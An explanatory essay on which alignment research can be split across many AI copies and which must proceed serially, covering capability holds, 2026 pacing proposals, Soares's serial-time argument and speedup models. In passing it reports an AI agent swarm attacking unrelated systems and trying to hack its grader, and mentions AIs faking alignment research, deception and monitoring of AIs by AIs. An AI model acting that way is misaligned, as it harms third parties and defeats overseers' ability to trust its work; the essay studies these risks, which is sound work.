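# Parallelizable and Serial Tasks in Alignment Research

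## Parallel work, serial work and a frozen level of AI capability

Alignment research studies how to make AI systems do what their developers and users intend, including systems more capable than the people who supervise them. Ten researchers would finish some alignment tasks much sooner than one would, but they would save little or no time on others. This difference has begun to matter in practice because AI models now do part of the research, and a company can add copies of a model far faster than it can hire people.

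Two tasks from the study of what happens inside a model illustrate the difference. Researchers can break a language model's internal activity down into many recurring patterns, called features. One feature may become active when a text concerns a particular city, another when computer code contains an error. Suppose a method has found 100,000 features and someone has to write a short description of each. The work splits easily because no description depends on any other. At five minutes each, one person would need about 8,300 hours, or four years of full-time work, while a hundred people would need a little over two weeks.

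The other task is to work out what the word "feature" should mean. At first, researchers often treated single neurons as the natural units of a network. They then found that many neurons respond to several unrelated things, so they turned to directions, which are weighted combinations of many neurons. Later they found that some concepts, such as the days of the week, lie on a circle instead of along a single direction, which put the definition in question again. Researchers discovered each problem only after working for a while with the previous answer. More researchers could have tried more variants at each stage, but they could not have started with the last problem.

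Workers can split a parallelizable task into parts and do them at the same time, so more workers finish it sooner. In a serial task, each step needs the result of the one before, so adding workers does not speed it up. Wall-clock time is the calendar time a task takes, as opposed to the total hours worked. The labelling job takes 8,300 hours of work whether one labeller does it or a hundred do, but a hundred finish it in less wall-clock time. A project's serial floor is the shortest wall-clock time it can take with any number of workers. For the labelling job, the floor is five minutes plus the time to write instructions and collect the answers. Nobody knows the floor for working out the meaning of "feature". The researcher Nate Soares has used a toy model to argue that part of alignment research needs years of serial work.

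Real projects mix parallel and serial work, and the two depend on each other. For example, if researchers adopt a new definition of a feature, the labellers might have to throw away their 100,000 descriptions and start again.

### What alignment researchers work on

Developers shape a model's behaviour largely by training it on examples and rewarding some outputs over others, but the model may learn something different from what they meant to teach. Dario Amodei (2026), chief executive of Anthropic, a leading AI company, describes a 2026 case in *We Must Pace the Frontier* involving OpenAI and the software company Hugging Face. A swarm of AI agents attacked computer systems unrelated to their task and tried to hack the program that graded them. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, Evan Hubinger, also of Anthropic, posting as evhub (2025), judged most current language models to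 be fairly well aligned but was still very worried about later ones.

The field has several research agendas. Evaluations test what a model can do and how it behaves, for instance how often it deceives a user. In interpretability, researchers try to explain a model's behaviour from its internal activity; Amodei has compared the goal to a very precise MRI scan. Model organisms are models that researchers deliberately give a flaw, such as a hidden goal, to study how the flaw arises and whether their methods detect it. In scalable oversight, researchers look for ways to supervise AI systems whose work people cannot judge unaided, for example by having weaker and more trusted models check it. Theory is the mathematical and philosophical study of what an aligned system would be and what one could prove about it.

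A second division, between empirical and conceptual alignment research, applies across the agendas. People test empirical research mainly by experiment and conceptual research mainly by thinking about it. *Three types of automated alignment work* (Cotton-Barratt, 2026) adds direct alignment work, the engineering job of making a particular system more aligned, for instance by auditing its training data.

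### Dividing a task, doing it and checking it

Whether workers can divide a task, whether an AI model can do it, and whether anyone can check the result are separate questions. Feature labelling makes them easy to confuse because it does reasonably well on all three. Workers can divide up the features, a language model can write the descriptions, and a researcher can test a description by using it to predict when the feature will activate on new text.

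Other tasks can be done by AI and graded by a computer, but only partly in parallel. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, had AI agents train known flaws out of a model, including deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). An agent proposes a training method, trains the model for about half an hour on one processor, checks its scores on public benchmarks and tries to do better. A laboratory can assign different agents to different flaws at the same time. But when each attempt uses the score of the last, a hundred attempts take at least fifty hours, and adding more agents does not reduce that time.

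The work of reading a million transcripts for signs that a model is hiding its intentions can be divided almost perfectly among many readers, and language models can do the reading. But if the readers find nothing, the model could be honest or could be hiding its intentions well. A mathematical proof can be nearly the opposite. Finding it may take a long chain of ideas, each depending on the one before, but once someone has written it in a formal language, a computer can check every line.

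Cotton-Barratt's categories mostly follow what AI can do and what people can check. On this account, AI agents are well suited to empirical work because designing and running experiments takes much the same skills as ordinary AI research. Conceptual work is harder to automate because it lacks a verifiable signal of progress. Cotton-Barratt also classes benchmark design as conceptual, although in current practice it is often the hardest part of an empirical project.

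How much conceptual work has to be done serially remains an open question. Thousands of copies of a model could each write an essay on the meaning of "feature" in an afternoon, but there would be too few people able to tell which essays were right. If somebody could reliably pick out the good ones, some work that looks like a chain of discoveries might turn out to be a search, which is easy to divide among many copies. Chen and colleagues contrast the flaws they benchmarked with hard-to-supervise tasks, such as scalable oversight, which have no clear criteria for success and on which human judgement is systematically wrong.

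### The capability hold

A capability hold is a period in which nobody builds an AI more capable than a set level, while existing models may run in large numbers. The AI workforce can still grow during a hold. Its owners can run more copies at once, as far as their chips and electricity allow, or make each copy work faster. Better engineering would help with both. *How to pace the US frontier*, a set of policy proposals from the AI Futures Project in summer 2026, predicts that people will keep making models cheaper to run even during a complete pause on training new ones.

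Running more copies of a model speeds up parallelizable work but doesn't reduce the minimum time that serial steps require. Running the model faster does reduce that minimum, but only for steps that consist of the model's own reasoning. A half-hour training run still takes half an hour even if the model reasons ten times faster.

Neither makes the model better at what it cannot do. Tasks at which it rarely succeeds are a partial exception. If each attempt has a one in a thousand chance of success and attempts are independent, a thousand copies have about a 63 percent chance (1 − 0.999^1000) of at least one success. Someone must still be able to recognise the success among the 999 or so failures. If the chance of success on each attempt is zero, adding copies does not help.

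Holding AI capability at a fixed level helps most when the remaining alignment work is parallelizable and the model can already do it. When the work is serial, a hold provides little beyond calendar time. The level at which capability is held matters for the same reason. AI Futures Project considers extra time more valuable late in AI development than early, partly because smarter AIs would be more useful for alignment. Redwood Research's *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?* advises handing the management of AI risk over to AIs only slightly more capable than the minimum needed to automate safety research, implementation and strategy.

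### The pacing proposals of 2026

Several proposals made the question practical in 2026. Most would slow capability growth without stopping it, and they differ considerably in how much of the safety work they would give to AI.

An open letter of 28 July popularized the name "pacing the frontier". According to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*, the first signatories were 1,134 employees of the leading AI companies, including Amodei. Deseret News (2026) reported that there were 1,376 signatories by 12 August. The signatories asked the US government to back an international effort to build the technical and political means of deliberately slowing automated AI development. They wanted the option of gaining time to deal with new risks, develop security measures and strengthen oversight. Their wording does not reserve any of these aims for AI or for people.

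Amodei's September essay proposes a three-step plan: outside evaluators with access like that of employees, coordination among companies in democratic countries, and coordination between governments worldwide. By pacing, Amodei means that companies take enough time to align and safeguard their models, not that they halt training. Amodei thinks an extra year or two spent on alignment before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk. The argument for using the time now depends more on studying models than on having them do the research. Amodei writes that slowing down in 2023 would have been like studying human psychology through experiments on bacteria, because the models of that time could not deceive or act coherently in the world. Current models can do both, so researchers can study these behaviors.

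*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), the sequel from the end of November, rejects a pause as infeasible and undesirable and outlines principles for legislation, including a speed limit on AI that improves AI. Amodei suggests a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, during which a company could not use a significantly more capable model to improve the capabilities of its successors (quoted in Lifland, 2026, *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*). Anthropic will try a 14-day version. Häggström (2026) reproduces this commitment in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* and ridicules the period as far too short. The commitment covers only research aimed at capabilities, so a new model could spend its first two weeks on alignment, although nothing in the commitment obliges Anthropic to use it that way.

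The delay involved is modest. Lifland, of AI Futures Project, estimates that the 60 to 90 days would delay the full automation of AI research by a median of about two months, and that the 14-day version would delay it by about two weeks if Anthropic kept to it throughout. Lifland thinks many years of slowdown are necessary, compared with Amodei's year or two.

In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, published on 18 November, Lifland's colleagues Larsen and Dean (2026) propose that AI companies disclose how they divide their computing power, or compute, that independent auditors verify the figures, and that companies then move compute away from capabilities research. Their illustrative company begins with 64 percent of its compute on capabilities research and 4 percent on other research, which includes safety. After the change, the shares are 19 and 11 percent. AI copies working on alignment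 would run mainly within the 11 percent. Larsen and Dean count any work that makes models more capable as capabilities research, even if it also makes them safer, so an alignment method that improves a model's general usefulness would have to compete for the reduced capabilities share. They estimate that a 15 percent cap starting in January 2027 would delay the intelligence explosion, a period of very rapid AI progress driven by AI itself, by about a year. They would use the year to put a more durable policy in place.

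The summer proposals from AI Futures Project would also require companies to spend a minimum share of their compute, for example 25 percent, on safety research and to publish the results. Another proposal was a temporary pause, which a government could enforce by requiring companies to spend all their compute on serving customers. This is the simplest way to hold AI capabilities fixed, but it would leave companies no compute for their own automated alignment research. Outside researchers could still buy access to the models. The group would like to allow some compute for safety work during such a pause, but expects regulators to have trouble telling safety research from capabilities research.

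AI labour has its largest role in Plan A. *AI 2040* (Kokotajlo, Larsen and colleagues, 2026), published on 9 July, presents this scenario as a recommendation, not a prediction. In it, the US and Chinese governments delay superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, until 2040. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*, by a blogger who wrote parts of the scenario, the two governments raise a common ceiling on capability step by step, then stop in the mid-2030s at AIs about as able as the most gifted people. This hold is meant to last roughly ten years, though in the story the governments hand some powers to AI after about five.

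While AI capability is frozen, billions of AIs work on alignment inside guarded data centres, watched by other AIs and by people. The early research has to make these AIs trustworthy, so that they do good alignment research instead of faking it. The plan is then to put tens of billions of researcher-years into the problem. In the best case, the AIs replace present-day systems with more mathematical ones that researchers can prove things about. They would also help decide what values an aligned AI should have.

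Those researcher-years are total labour, spread over at most a decade of calendar time. A chain of discoveries that takes people fifteen years would not fit into that decade unless the AIs also completed each step faster than people do.

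## The argument that part of alignment research needs years in sequence

Nate Soares works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit known for theoretical research on alignment. His 2022 toy model was a reply to researchers who defended building more capable AI by saying it helped alignment even more, for example by producing two units of alignment progress for each unit of capability progress. Soares objected that such work mostly gains labour that extra people could have supplied anyway, and uses up calendar time, which extra people cannot supply.

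### A floor of 25 years

Suppose that aligning an artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI with roughly the full range of human intellectual abilities, takes 1,000 person-years of research. If 900 of those person-years divide into pieces of five years each, 180 people could finish them in five years. Soares thought it more realistic that this part would take 1,800 people ten years, with a tenth of them doing the job correctly half the time, which also comes to 900 person-years. The other 100 person-years form four pieces of 25 years each, and adding people would not shorten any of them.

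If the four long pieces can run side by side, the work takes at least 25 years, however many researchers are hired. Forty are enough to finish in that time. Four of them take one long piece each, and the other 36 do five short pieces each, which also takes 25 years.

Now suppose AGI is 26 years away, so the project would finish with a year to spare. Some research then completes all 900 divisible person-years at once, but also brings AGI forward by two years. When AGI arrives in year 24, the people on the long pieces have done 96 of their 100 person-years. The project is 99.6 percent complete but needs one more year, which Soares considers fatal.

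Soares made up the numbers and said the real picture was more complicated. His conclusion assumes that some necessary part of the work takes a long time however many people work on it, and that nearly finished work is no better than none. One reader disputed the need for a complete theory, arguing that a practical craft of alignment might be good enough for AIs of about human ability, and that those AIs could help improve the craft before anyone built more capable ones. Safety work would then only have to stay one step ahead of capability. This requires capability to rise gradually and developers to wait whenever the craft falls behind. A capability hold would oblige them to wait.

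Another reader asked whether building AGI has a serial part too. If it does, only work on that part brings AGI closer, and a researcher who advances the divisible parts of both AGI and alignment barely shortens the time available for alignment. Soares's warning would then apply in full only to capability research on the serial part, and it is hard for the researchers doing the work to tell which research that is.

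### Sorting the work

Soares's rule of thumb is that alignment work is more parallelizable the closer it is to observing how existing systems behave, because many people can make observations at once. It is more serial the more it depends on a good theoretical framework. Soares placed much of the field's current work in between.

For Soares, the clearest example of work that can be done in parallel is a kind of psychology of an artificial mind. If developers had built an AI whose thinking people could in principle follow, and had good tools for looking inside it, a very large staff could divide up the mind and work out what it was thinking and how. This one job might take up most of the person-years ever spent on alignment. But Soares doubted that the field would get that far, and both preconditions may depend on serial work. The clearest example of serial work is finding the right concepts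 for thinking about minds and about optimization, the process by which a system steers towards a goal.

Interpretability mixes the two kinds of work, and one reader pointed out that some of its discoveries need a sufficiently capable model to study. The filters learned by small image networks trained on handwritten digits mean little to people, but many of those in deep networks trained on photographs are readable. Amodei made a similar point in his remark about studying psychology through bacteria. Capability progress can therefore use up serial time and also allow a serial step to begin. A pause in capability progress that starts after such models exist keeps this benefit without using up more serial time.

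Putting serial work first is also difficult in practice, because research directors have to know which work is serial, and they often learn this only from the results of parallel work. For instance, more people looking at neurons could well have found sooner that single neurons were the wrong units. A large programme of observation may therefore speed up serial conceptual work, without doing any of it, by showing sooner that a concept fails.

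### Why new concepts might take a generation

Soares bases his case for the 25-year pieces on his reading of the history of mathematics and physics. Some advances seem to have needed one person to withdraw for years and rework the basic concepts, as with Einstein's general relativity or Alexander Grothendieck's rebuilding of algebraic geometry. Soares also describes a slower pattern, in which a field develops around subtly wrong concepts. The people who develop these concepts create many useful techniques but get used to seeing the problem in one way. Their students learn the techniques while still young enough to try another angle, and some of them replace the concepts. Soares sees this pattern in analysis, quantum physics, and the mathematical study of logic and proof.

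If alignment needs three such rounds, a five-year emergency effort is too short for them, however many people join. Soares thought that even 25 years would be fast for that kind of change.

In this account, part of the delay comes from training people in a half-right theory, and part from the time it takes to persuade people of a better one. Soares quotes the physicist Max Planck's remark that new scientific truths prevail because their opponents die. Slow persuasion is a serious problem if the unconvinced people run an AI company, but less of one if a small group can use a correct idea without waiting for the rest of the field.

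The historical evidence is thin, because Soares names a few striking cases and does not count how often fields advanced in other ways. One reader objected that both Einstein and Grothendieck owed much to collaborators. Einstein, for example, learned the geometry he needed for general relativity with help from the mathematician Marcel Grossmann. Another reader pointed out that machine learning has progressed without decades of building up concepts, so the comparison with mathematics and physics already assumes that alignment is a theoretical problem.

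In engineering, by contrast, technology often advances quickly in wartime, when governments put many people and a lot of money into it. A defender of Soares replied that alignment was not yet engineering, because nobody could say what a solution would involve even in principle. Once someone could, an enormous number of engineers might work on the details in parallel. Successful projects are also easier to remember than failed ones. Apollo reached the Moon, but the American projects for a nuclear-powered cruise missile and a spacecraft driven by atomic explosions never produced a usable vehicle, and Japan's Fifth Generation computer programme was a disappointment.

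Part of alignment has become more like engineering since that exchange, including the removal of known flaws, a task Chen and colleagues gave to AI agents. Soares's argument now applies mainly to the remaining problems, and there is no agreement on how much of alignment they make up.

### Researchers who do not stack

In a companion argument from 2023, Soares gave another reason to expect that alignment research has a long minimum duration. Researchers "stack" if a team four times as large finishes in about a quarter of the time, and in Soares's experience, leading alignment researchers do not stack. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Paul Christiano, two of the field's early figures, have research programmes that do not help each other. John Wentworth's later programme sped up neither of them, and neither did Adam Shimi's or Vanessa Kosoy's. A like-minded colleague and good practical support might double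 one leader's speed, but the next person able to lead research then pursues a different direction.

Soares had tried several ways of getting such people to lead work in one direction together, and failed. He explains that there are very many possible approaches, and most people cannot make progress without an intuition to guide them, but two people with useful intuitions will rarely have the same one.

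Soares illustrates the consequence by imagining that every researcher's approach would succeed, but only after 30 years. The first success then comes 30 years after the first researcher started, however many others join. Readers objected to the fixed length, though Soares had already granted that real paths differ. When path lengths vary, many independent attempts raise the chance that one finishes early, but none can take less than the minimum time that any approach needs. How much parallel exploration helps therefore depends on the length of the shortest workable path, which nobody has measured.

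Alignment researchers' efforts may fail to combine partly because of habits that the field could change. One reader blamed the online forums where much of this research appears, which reward people for inventing their own terms and methods, while academic journals expect authors to build on earlier work. In this reader's view, the field could have saved several years by starting from existing neuroscience on prediction and agency.

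Another reader, with experience in academia, guessed that two competent researchers interested in the same topic have between a 1 in 200 and a 1 in 1,000 chance of making each other more productive on a new problem. Ten researchers form 45 pairs, so at those odds there would probably be no such pair among them. A hundred researchers form 4,950 pairs, of which about 5 to 25 would work. If the guess is roughly right, the field Soares was looking at was too small for researchers to find people who made them more productive, and a larger field would do better.

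Pursuing separate directions can also help people who enter the field later, because they can read why earlier approaches ran into trouble and avoid repeating them. Soares accepts something close to this but concludes, more pessimistically, that perhaps only people who grew up with the first generation's failures can see the workable approaches.

### Training leaders and dividing theory

Ryan Kidd, of the research training programme MATS, proposed a more hopeful policy in response to the same shortage of time. In *Parallelizing AI alignment research*, Kidd (2023) argued that the existing teams might not have enough serial time to finish, so the field should start more teams. The field had no settled theory, Kidd argued, and needed more plans, preferably ones that would not all fail for the same reason. Kidd also wanted organizations to stay small, because those that outgrow their capacity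 to manage research lose their focus. Kidd thus wanted more of something close to what worried Soares about separate directions.

The number of people who can lead research limits this expansion. Kidd noted that training camps can produce many engineers because the camps need only machine learning tutors, who are plentiful. Research leads are much scarcer. Redwood Research had shrunk partly because it could not find or train enough research managers, while MIRI ended a long hiring freeze and hired five people as soon as one suitable lead joined. Kidd therefore recommended close mentoring alongside other researchers, so that newcomers absorb what an experienced researcher knows and then criticize it. This also takes time, though probably far less than a generation.

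Conjecture, a London company, had already run a small test of whether a programme can produce such leads on purpose. Its *How to Diversify Conceptual Alignment* (2022) argued that the field needed many more conceptual approaches and that the mentoring available to newcomers concentrated on the few that existed. Conjecture therefore ran an incubator, Refine, to produce researchers with radically different agendas. *What I Learned Running Refine* (2022) reported that none of the five participants had become such a researcher. Two were pursuing their own ideas, which stayed fairly close to established approaches, one was still developing an agenda, one had turned to building up the field, and one needed more training.

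Conjecture blamed its own execution, including advertising in places that attracted similar people. All five participants said they would highly recommend the programme, and they learned a lot about the problem. One small cohort is weak evidence, but it suggests that new directions are hard to produce on demand. Conjecture also questioned the aim in its review, because training people to find new directions leaves the hard question of what would solve alignment to the next generation, which is a poor choice if there is little time.

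Other proposals are meant to speed up or divide the theoretical work. The simplest is to relieve a researcher of all other tasks, from cooking to literature searches, and keep expert tutors on call. This speeds up one sequence of work without dividing it. Another is to form hundreds of small teams, each with a mathematician, a programmer, a machine learning theorist and a good manager, in the hope that one in a hundred succeeds.

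A more ambitious idea is to break a hard question into pieces so small that nobody needs to understand the whole. In 2018, 103 volunteer programmers tried a version of this on mathematical puzzles. Each worked for ten minutes, then handed the notes and code to someone who had not seen the problem before. One person working alone would have needed 20 to 90 minutes per puzzle. The volunteers started 40 puzzles and spent 48 hours on them, an average of 72 minutes per puzzle, but solved only four. One puzzle went through 41 people, and the code still had a mistake in a single line at the end.

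The volunteers had little practice, and many puzzles got only a few turns. They also worked one after another, so the trial didn't test how fast people finish when they work simultaneously. It does show that understanding what others have done can take a lot of time, since some volunteers spent their whole ten minutes reading. Those who found a clearly described next step, such as writing a fast test for prime numbers, could make progress without knowing the rest.

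The difficulty for theory is that somebody has to write such steps. Many problems divide well, but a single subproblem that one person has to understand as a whole limits how quickly the entire project can finish. The long pieces in Soares's model are subproblems of this kind.

### From human careers to AI researchers

The 25-year pieces describe human careers, and a good part of a career goes into learning what others already know. AI researchers can skip most of this. The economist Trammell (2026) points out in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* that new copies of an AI can start with the same trained network and the same working information, and can share code and experiment logs. The volunteers who spent ten minutes reading each other's notes had no such advantage. Trammell expects a large but limited one-time gain in how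 many researchers can usefully work together, since even a million AIs would still have to combine their results and avoid repeating each other's work.

Thinking time can also shrink. At fifty times human speed, 25 years of pure thought would take six months. The time needed for experiments would not shrink in proportion, because faster thinking does not shorten a training run.

The generational argument is harder to apply to AI copies. A fresh copy has no career invested in the old concepts and no reputation to defend, so the part of the delay that comes from stubbornness might disappear. However, every copy has learned from the same literature, including whatever is subtly wrong in it. Human students learn from that literature too, but they differ from one another, which gives each generation a source of new approaches that copies may lack. Trammell suggests, for example, that a hundred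 Einsteins might have advanced quantum mechanics more slowly than one Einstein and one Bohr.

This is nearly the opposite of the problem Soares describes with stacking. Human researchers struggle to combine their work because their intuitions differ, whereas copies of one model should easily continue each other's work but struggle to pursue different approaches. An AI workforce would then be best at following an approach that somebody has already chosen. Trammell thinks further training could eventually make AI teams more varied than human ones. A capability hold might allow that training if it bans only more capable models and lets companies train different ones at the same level, but a pause that reserves all computing power for customers would rule it out.

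Soares has not treated AI labour as a way to avoid the minimum serial time that alignment research needs. In *AI as a science, and three obstacles to alignment strategies*, Soares no longer considers it feasible to finish alignment before capabilities arrive, barring some unusually impressive theoretical success. Soares argues that AIs would be able to help with capabilities long before they could help with alignment, and that once they could help with alignment, they might not be willing to. A hold would answer part of this objection by keeping AIs off capability research while it lasted, but it would not make them able to do the conceptual work, or willing to do it honestly.

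## Models of how far extra researchers shorten a project

The long pieces of work Soares describes set a minimum length for the whole project. Similarly, *The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026) recounts how Gene Amdahl showed in 1967 that the part of a program that must run in sequence limits how much adding processors can speed it up. The part of a research project that must be done in sequence also limits how much adding researchers can shorten it.

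### Amdahl's law and a 100-week project

Suppose that a fraction f of a project divides evenly among workers and the rest has to happen in order. If one worker needs time T for the whole project, N workers need fT/N for the divisible part and still need (1 − f)T for the rest. Dividing the old time by the new time gives the speedup:

speedup = 1 / ((1 − f) + f/N)

As N grows, f/N approaches zero and the speedup approaches 1/(1 − f). If 90 percent of the work is divisible, the speedup cannot exceed tenfold, however many workers are added. The formula also applies when part of a job is sped up in other ways. In *AI, Bottlenecks and Reality*, Duraisamy (2025) applies it to AI in science to show that if AI does 40 percent of the work 90 times faster, the whole job goes only about 1.65 times faster.

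Take an invented alignment project that would occupy one researcher for 100 weeks. Seventy weeks are divisible labour, such as labelling features and reading transcripts. Another 20 are serial thinking, and the researcher spends the last 10 waiting for training runs. If N copies of an AI model do the work, each at s times human speed, the project takes

70/(N × s) + 20/s + 10 weeks.

| Workforce | Divisible labour | Serial thinking | Waiting | Total weeks | Speedup |
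|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 copy, human speed | 70 | 20 | 10 | 100 | 1 |
| 100 copies, human speed | 0.7 | 20 | 10 | 30.7 | 3.3 |
| 1 copy, five times faster | 14 | 4 | 10 | 28 | 3.6 |
| 100 copies, five times faster | 0.14 | 4 | 10 | 14.1 | 7.1 |
| Unlimited copies and speed | 0 | 0 | 10 | 10 | 10 |

A single fast copy finishes the project sooner than a hundred copies working at human speed, although it supplies only a twentieth as much labour. It saves time on the serial thinking, which takes 20 weeks at human speed however many copies there are. The project takes at least 10 weeks with any amount of labour because of the wait for training runs.

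A company might therefore gain by using its chips to run fewer, faster copies, even though running each copy faster usually takes more computing power per unit of work, because chips are most efficient when they handle many requests together. Ten copies at twice human speed would finish in 23.5 weeks, seven weeks sooner than a hundred at human speed.

With a hundred fast copies, waiting for experiments takes up 10 of the 14.1 weeks, so the next improvement has to come from shortening them. The largest training runs now take three months or more, according to *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026). Developers can avoid some of these runs by repeatedly improving a model they have already trained, but nobody knows how far that can go.

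Amdahl's law applies to a project of fixed size. John Gustafson pointed out in 1988 that people with more processors often solve a bigger problem in the same time. Similarly, during a capability hold of set length, a larger workforce could label more features or test more training methods. The extra work helps when alignment benefits from wider coverage, but not when progress depends on one missing concept.

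The formula also leaves out the time workers spend keeping each other informed. Fred Brooks observed in 1975 that this overhead grows roughly with the square of a team's size. If every pair of workers on the 100-week project had to talk for one hour, each of 100 workers would lose about two and a half weeks, and the project would take 33 weeks. With 1,000 workers, each would lose 25 weeks and the project would take 55. AI copies would also spend time reading each other's notes, though they can exchange them much faster than people can.

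### Progress as a power of labour

Economists who study growth usually describe research with a smooth curve instead of a list of tasks. The standard form, as Trammell and Korinek (2023) give it in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, is

growth rate of technology ∝ A^(−β) × L^λ

where A is the level of technology and L is the number of researchers. The exponent β measures how much harder new ideas become to find as technology advances. The exponent λ measures how well researchers work in parallel. If λ is 1, doubling the researchers doubles the rate of progress. Below 1, some of the extra effort goes to waste, for instance because people duplicate each other's work. With λ = 0.5, progress rises with the square root of labour, so 100 times the labour gives 10 times the progress.

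When technology and the number of researchers both grow steadily, technology grows λ/β times as fast as the number of researchers, so historical data reveal only this ratio, not λ itself. One estimate for the whole economy puts the ratio at about one third. A λ of 0.2 with a β of 0.6 would fit that estimate, and so would a λ of 0.9 with a β of 2.7. But if the number of researchers suddenly rose a hundredfold, progress would become 2.5 times as fast in the first case and 63 times as fast in the second.

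People who model AI research therefore have to choose a value of λ on weak evidence. Davidson and Houlden (2025) use λ = 0.6 in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, written for the research organisation Forethought. They also assume that labour and experimental computing power each account for half of the input to AI software research. With compute fixed, the exponent on the number of copies is then 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3. They use an exponent of 0.5 for thinking speed, because a faster researcher does not duplicate anybody's work.

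In one example using these values, an AI company replaces each human researcher with 30 equally able copies that think 30 times as fast. The extra copies make progress 2.8 times faster and the extra speed makes it 5.5 times faster, for a combined gain of about 15 times. The company would need about 290 copies per researcher, all thinking at human speed, to match the gain from the extra speed.

Davidson and Houlden say they know of no good evidence for the value of λ, and the equal weights for labour and compute are also an assumption. They compared the result with surveys in which AI researchers' answers implied gains of 10 to 28 times, then settled on a cautious median of 8 and a range from 2 to 32. All of these numbers are about improving AI software, and nobody has estimated λ for alignment research.

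Chan and colleagues get a very different value, λ = 1.40, by averaging earlier estimates from three subfields of AI. Taken literally, this means that doubling the number of researchers multiplies progress by 2.6, so each researcher becomes more productive as the field grows. A more likely explanation is that some of the progress attributed to researchers came from computing power, which grew rapidly over the same years. Chan and colleagues warn of this problem, and also that the underlying study measured labour by counting authors on published papers.

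The choice of formula matters even more than the choice of λ. The table compares the speedups from changing only the number of copies in the invented 100-week project with the speedups from two power laws.

| Labour multiplied by | 100-week project | λ = 0.5 | Davidson and Houlden's exponent of 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.7 | 3.2 | 2.0 |
| 100 | 3.3 | 10 | 4.0 |
| 10,000 | 3.3 | 100 | 16 |
| 1,000,000 | 3.3 | 1,000 | 63 |

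The 100-week project and the 0.3 power law give nearly the same speedup for a hundredfold increase in researchers, so studying teams that size would do little to distinguish them. They differ greatly for the increases that AI could bring. The leading companies employ thousands of researchers, while Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI's chips could run the equivalent of 2 million to 200 million if expert-level AI cost about as much to run as current models.

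### A ceiling on useful researchers

Trammell objects that in these growth models, enough researchers can produce any rate of progress, whatever the value of λ. As a counterexample, Trammell describes a team trying to raise a robot factory's productivity. However many of today's engineers join the team, productivity will not double within ten minutes, because they have to find, install and test improvements, probably over several rounds.

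Trammell adds a quantity called parallelization technology, meaning the tools and methods that let researchers divide work, do it at the same time and combine the results. Examples would include a simulator of the factory's production line, which would let engineers test many changes at once, and the software Anthropic uses to coordinate teams of AI agents. Useful research effort is then the labour available or the labour this technology can put to use, whichever is smaller. If a laboratory has 5,000 copies but can keep only 1,000 usefully busy, buying more won't increase its useful research effort until its methods improve.

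Trammell believes that research has mostly been short of researchers, and only rarely of ways to use them. If so, the historical record contains little information about the maximum speedup that extra researchers can provide.

Even with a huge number of chips, researchers could not avoid the problem by running every possible experiment at once and choosing the best result. Trammell calculates that even if each parameter of a 10-trillion-parameter model could take only two values, there would be 2^(10 trillion) possible models, and light would need far longer than the age of the universe to cross a building that stored them all. Researchers therefore have to choose their experiments, and they choose better once they know how earlier ones turned out.

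One limit Trammell describes is the serial depth of experiments. Most computations in a training run depend on the results of earlier ones. More chips allow more runs in parallel, but only faster chips or better methods shorten each run. The other limit is the coordination of thinking. AI researchers have to learn from one another, spread out over promising directions, and combine their results without duplicating work.

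Once AI does all the research and improves itself, growth depends on how fast parallelization technology improves. If this technology keeps up with the growing supply of AI labour, the usual models still hold, including any predictions of explosive growth. If it improves more slowly than the labour supply grows but faster than technology in general, the explosive growth still comes, but later. If it improves only fast enough to support steady exponential growth, automation may raise the growth rate without making it accelerate indefinitely.

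To find out which case applies, Trammell proposes giving increasingly large groups of AI agents the same well-defined problem and measuring their progress over a fixed period. The suggested problem is to make NanoGPT, a small language model, train more efficiently. Because every group starts from the same point, the experiment could separate the effect of crowding from the tendency of ideas to get harder to find. Researchers could see how many agents can work on the problem before they begin to duplicate work, and whether better coordination tools raise that number. Under a power law, each tenfold increase in agents would multiply progress by the same factor, whereas with a ceiling the gains would level off.

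METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, has done part of the groundwork by studying the public contest to train NanoGPT faster. It estimates that each further 1 percent improvement costs very roughly $2,500 in human labour. METR wants to find the budget at which people become more cost-effective than AI agents, whereas the ceiling concerns calendar time. A cheaper study could check whether the contest's past improvements work independently of one another. If most do, people could have found them simultaneously, but if many work only in combination with earlier ones, the order probably mattered.

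NanoGPT is also a favourable case, because a computer can measure how long training takes. A high ceiling there would be encouraging for removing known flaws from models, where agents also have scores to work with, but it would be weak evidence about how many copies could usefully work on defining "feature".

### When the AI is frozen but coordination improves

Trammell expects automation to speed up research in ways besides adding researchers, such as by making each AI more intelligent. A capability hold rules out that increase in intelligence, but people and AIs can still find better ways to divide tasks, keep shared records or check for duplicated work. Trammell and Korinek sketch a model in which the maximum rate of progress rises as technology advances. During a hold, that rise would have to come from technology other than more capable AI.

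Suppose, for example, that a hold begins with a million copies, each as productive as a human researcher, and with coordination methods that can keep only 1,000 of them usefully busy. If the methods never improve, a ten-year hold yields 10,000 useful researcher-years out of the 10 million that the copies run. If the number of useful copies doubles every year, the hold yields 1,000 researcher-years in the first year, 2,000 in the second and 512,000 in the tenth, for a total of about 1.02 million. Half of this comes in the last year, and a two-year hold would yield only 3,000. Under these assumptions, a long hold achieves far more per year than a short one, and the most valuable research in the early years is on coordination.

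Such steady doubling is optimistic, because improving coordination itself requires serial research, and a model of fixed ability may be able to manage only limited complexity. Better coordination also shortens a chain of dependent discoveries only if it breaks the chain into parts that can be worked on in parallel. In the 100-week project, a method that let a hundred copies at human speed divide half of the serial thinking among themselves would cut the time from 30.7 weeks to 20.8.

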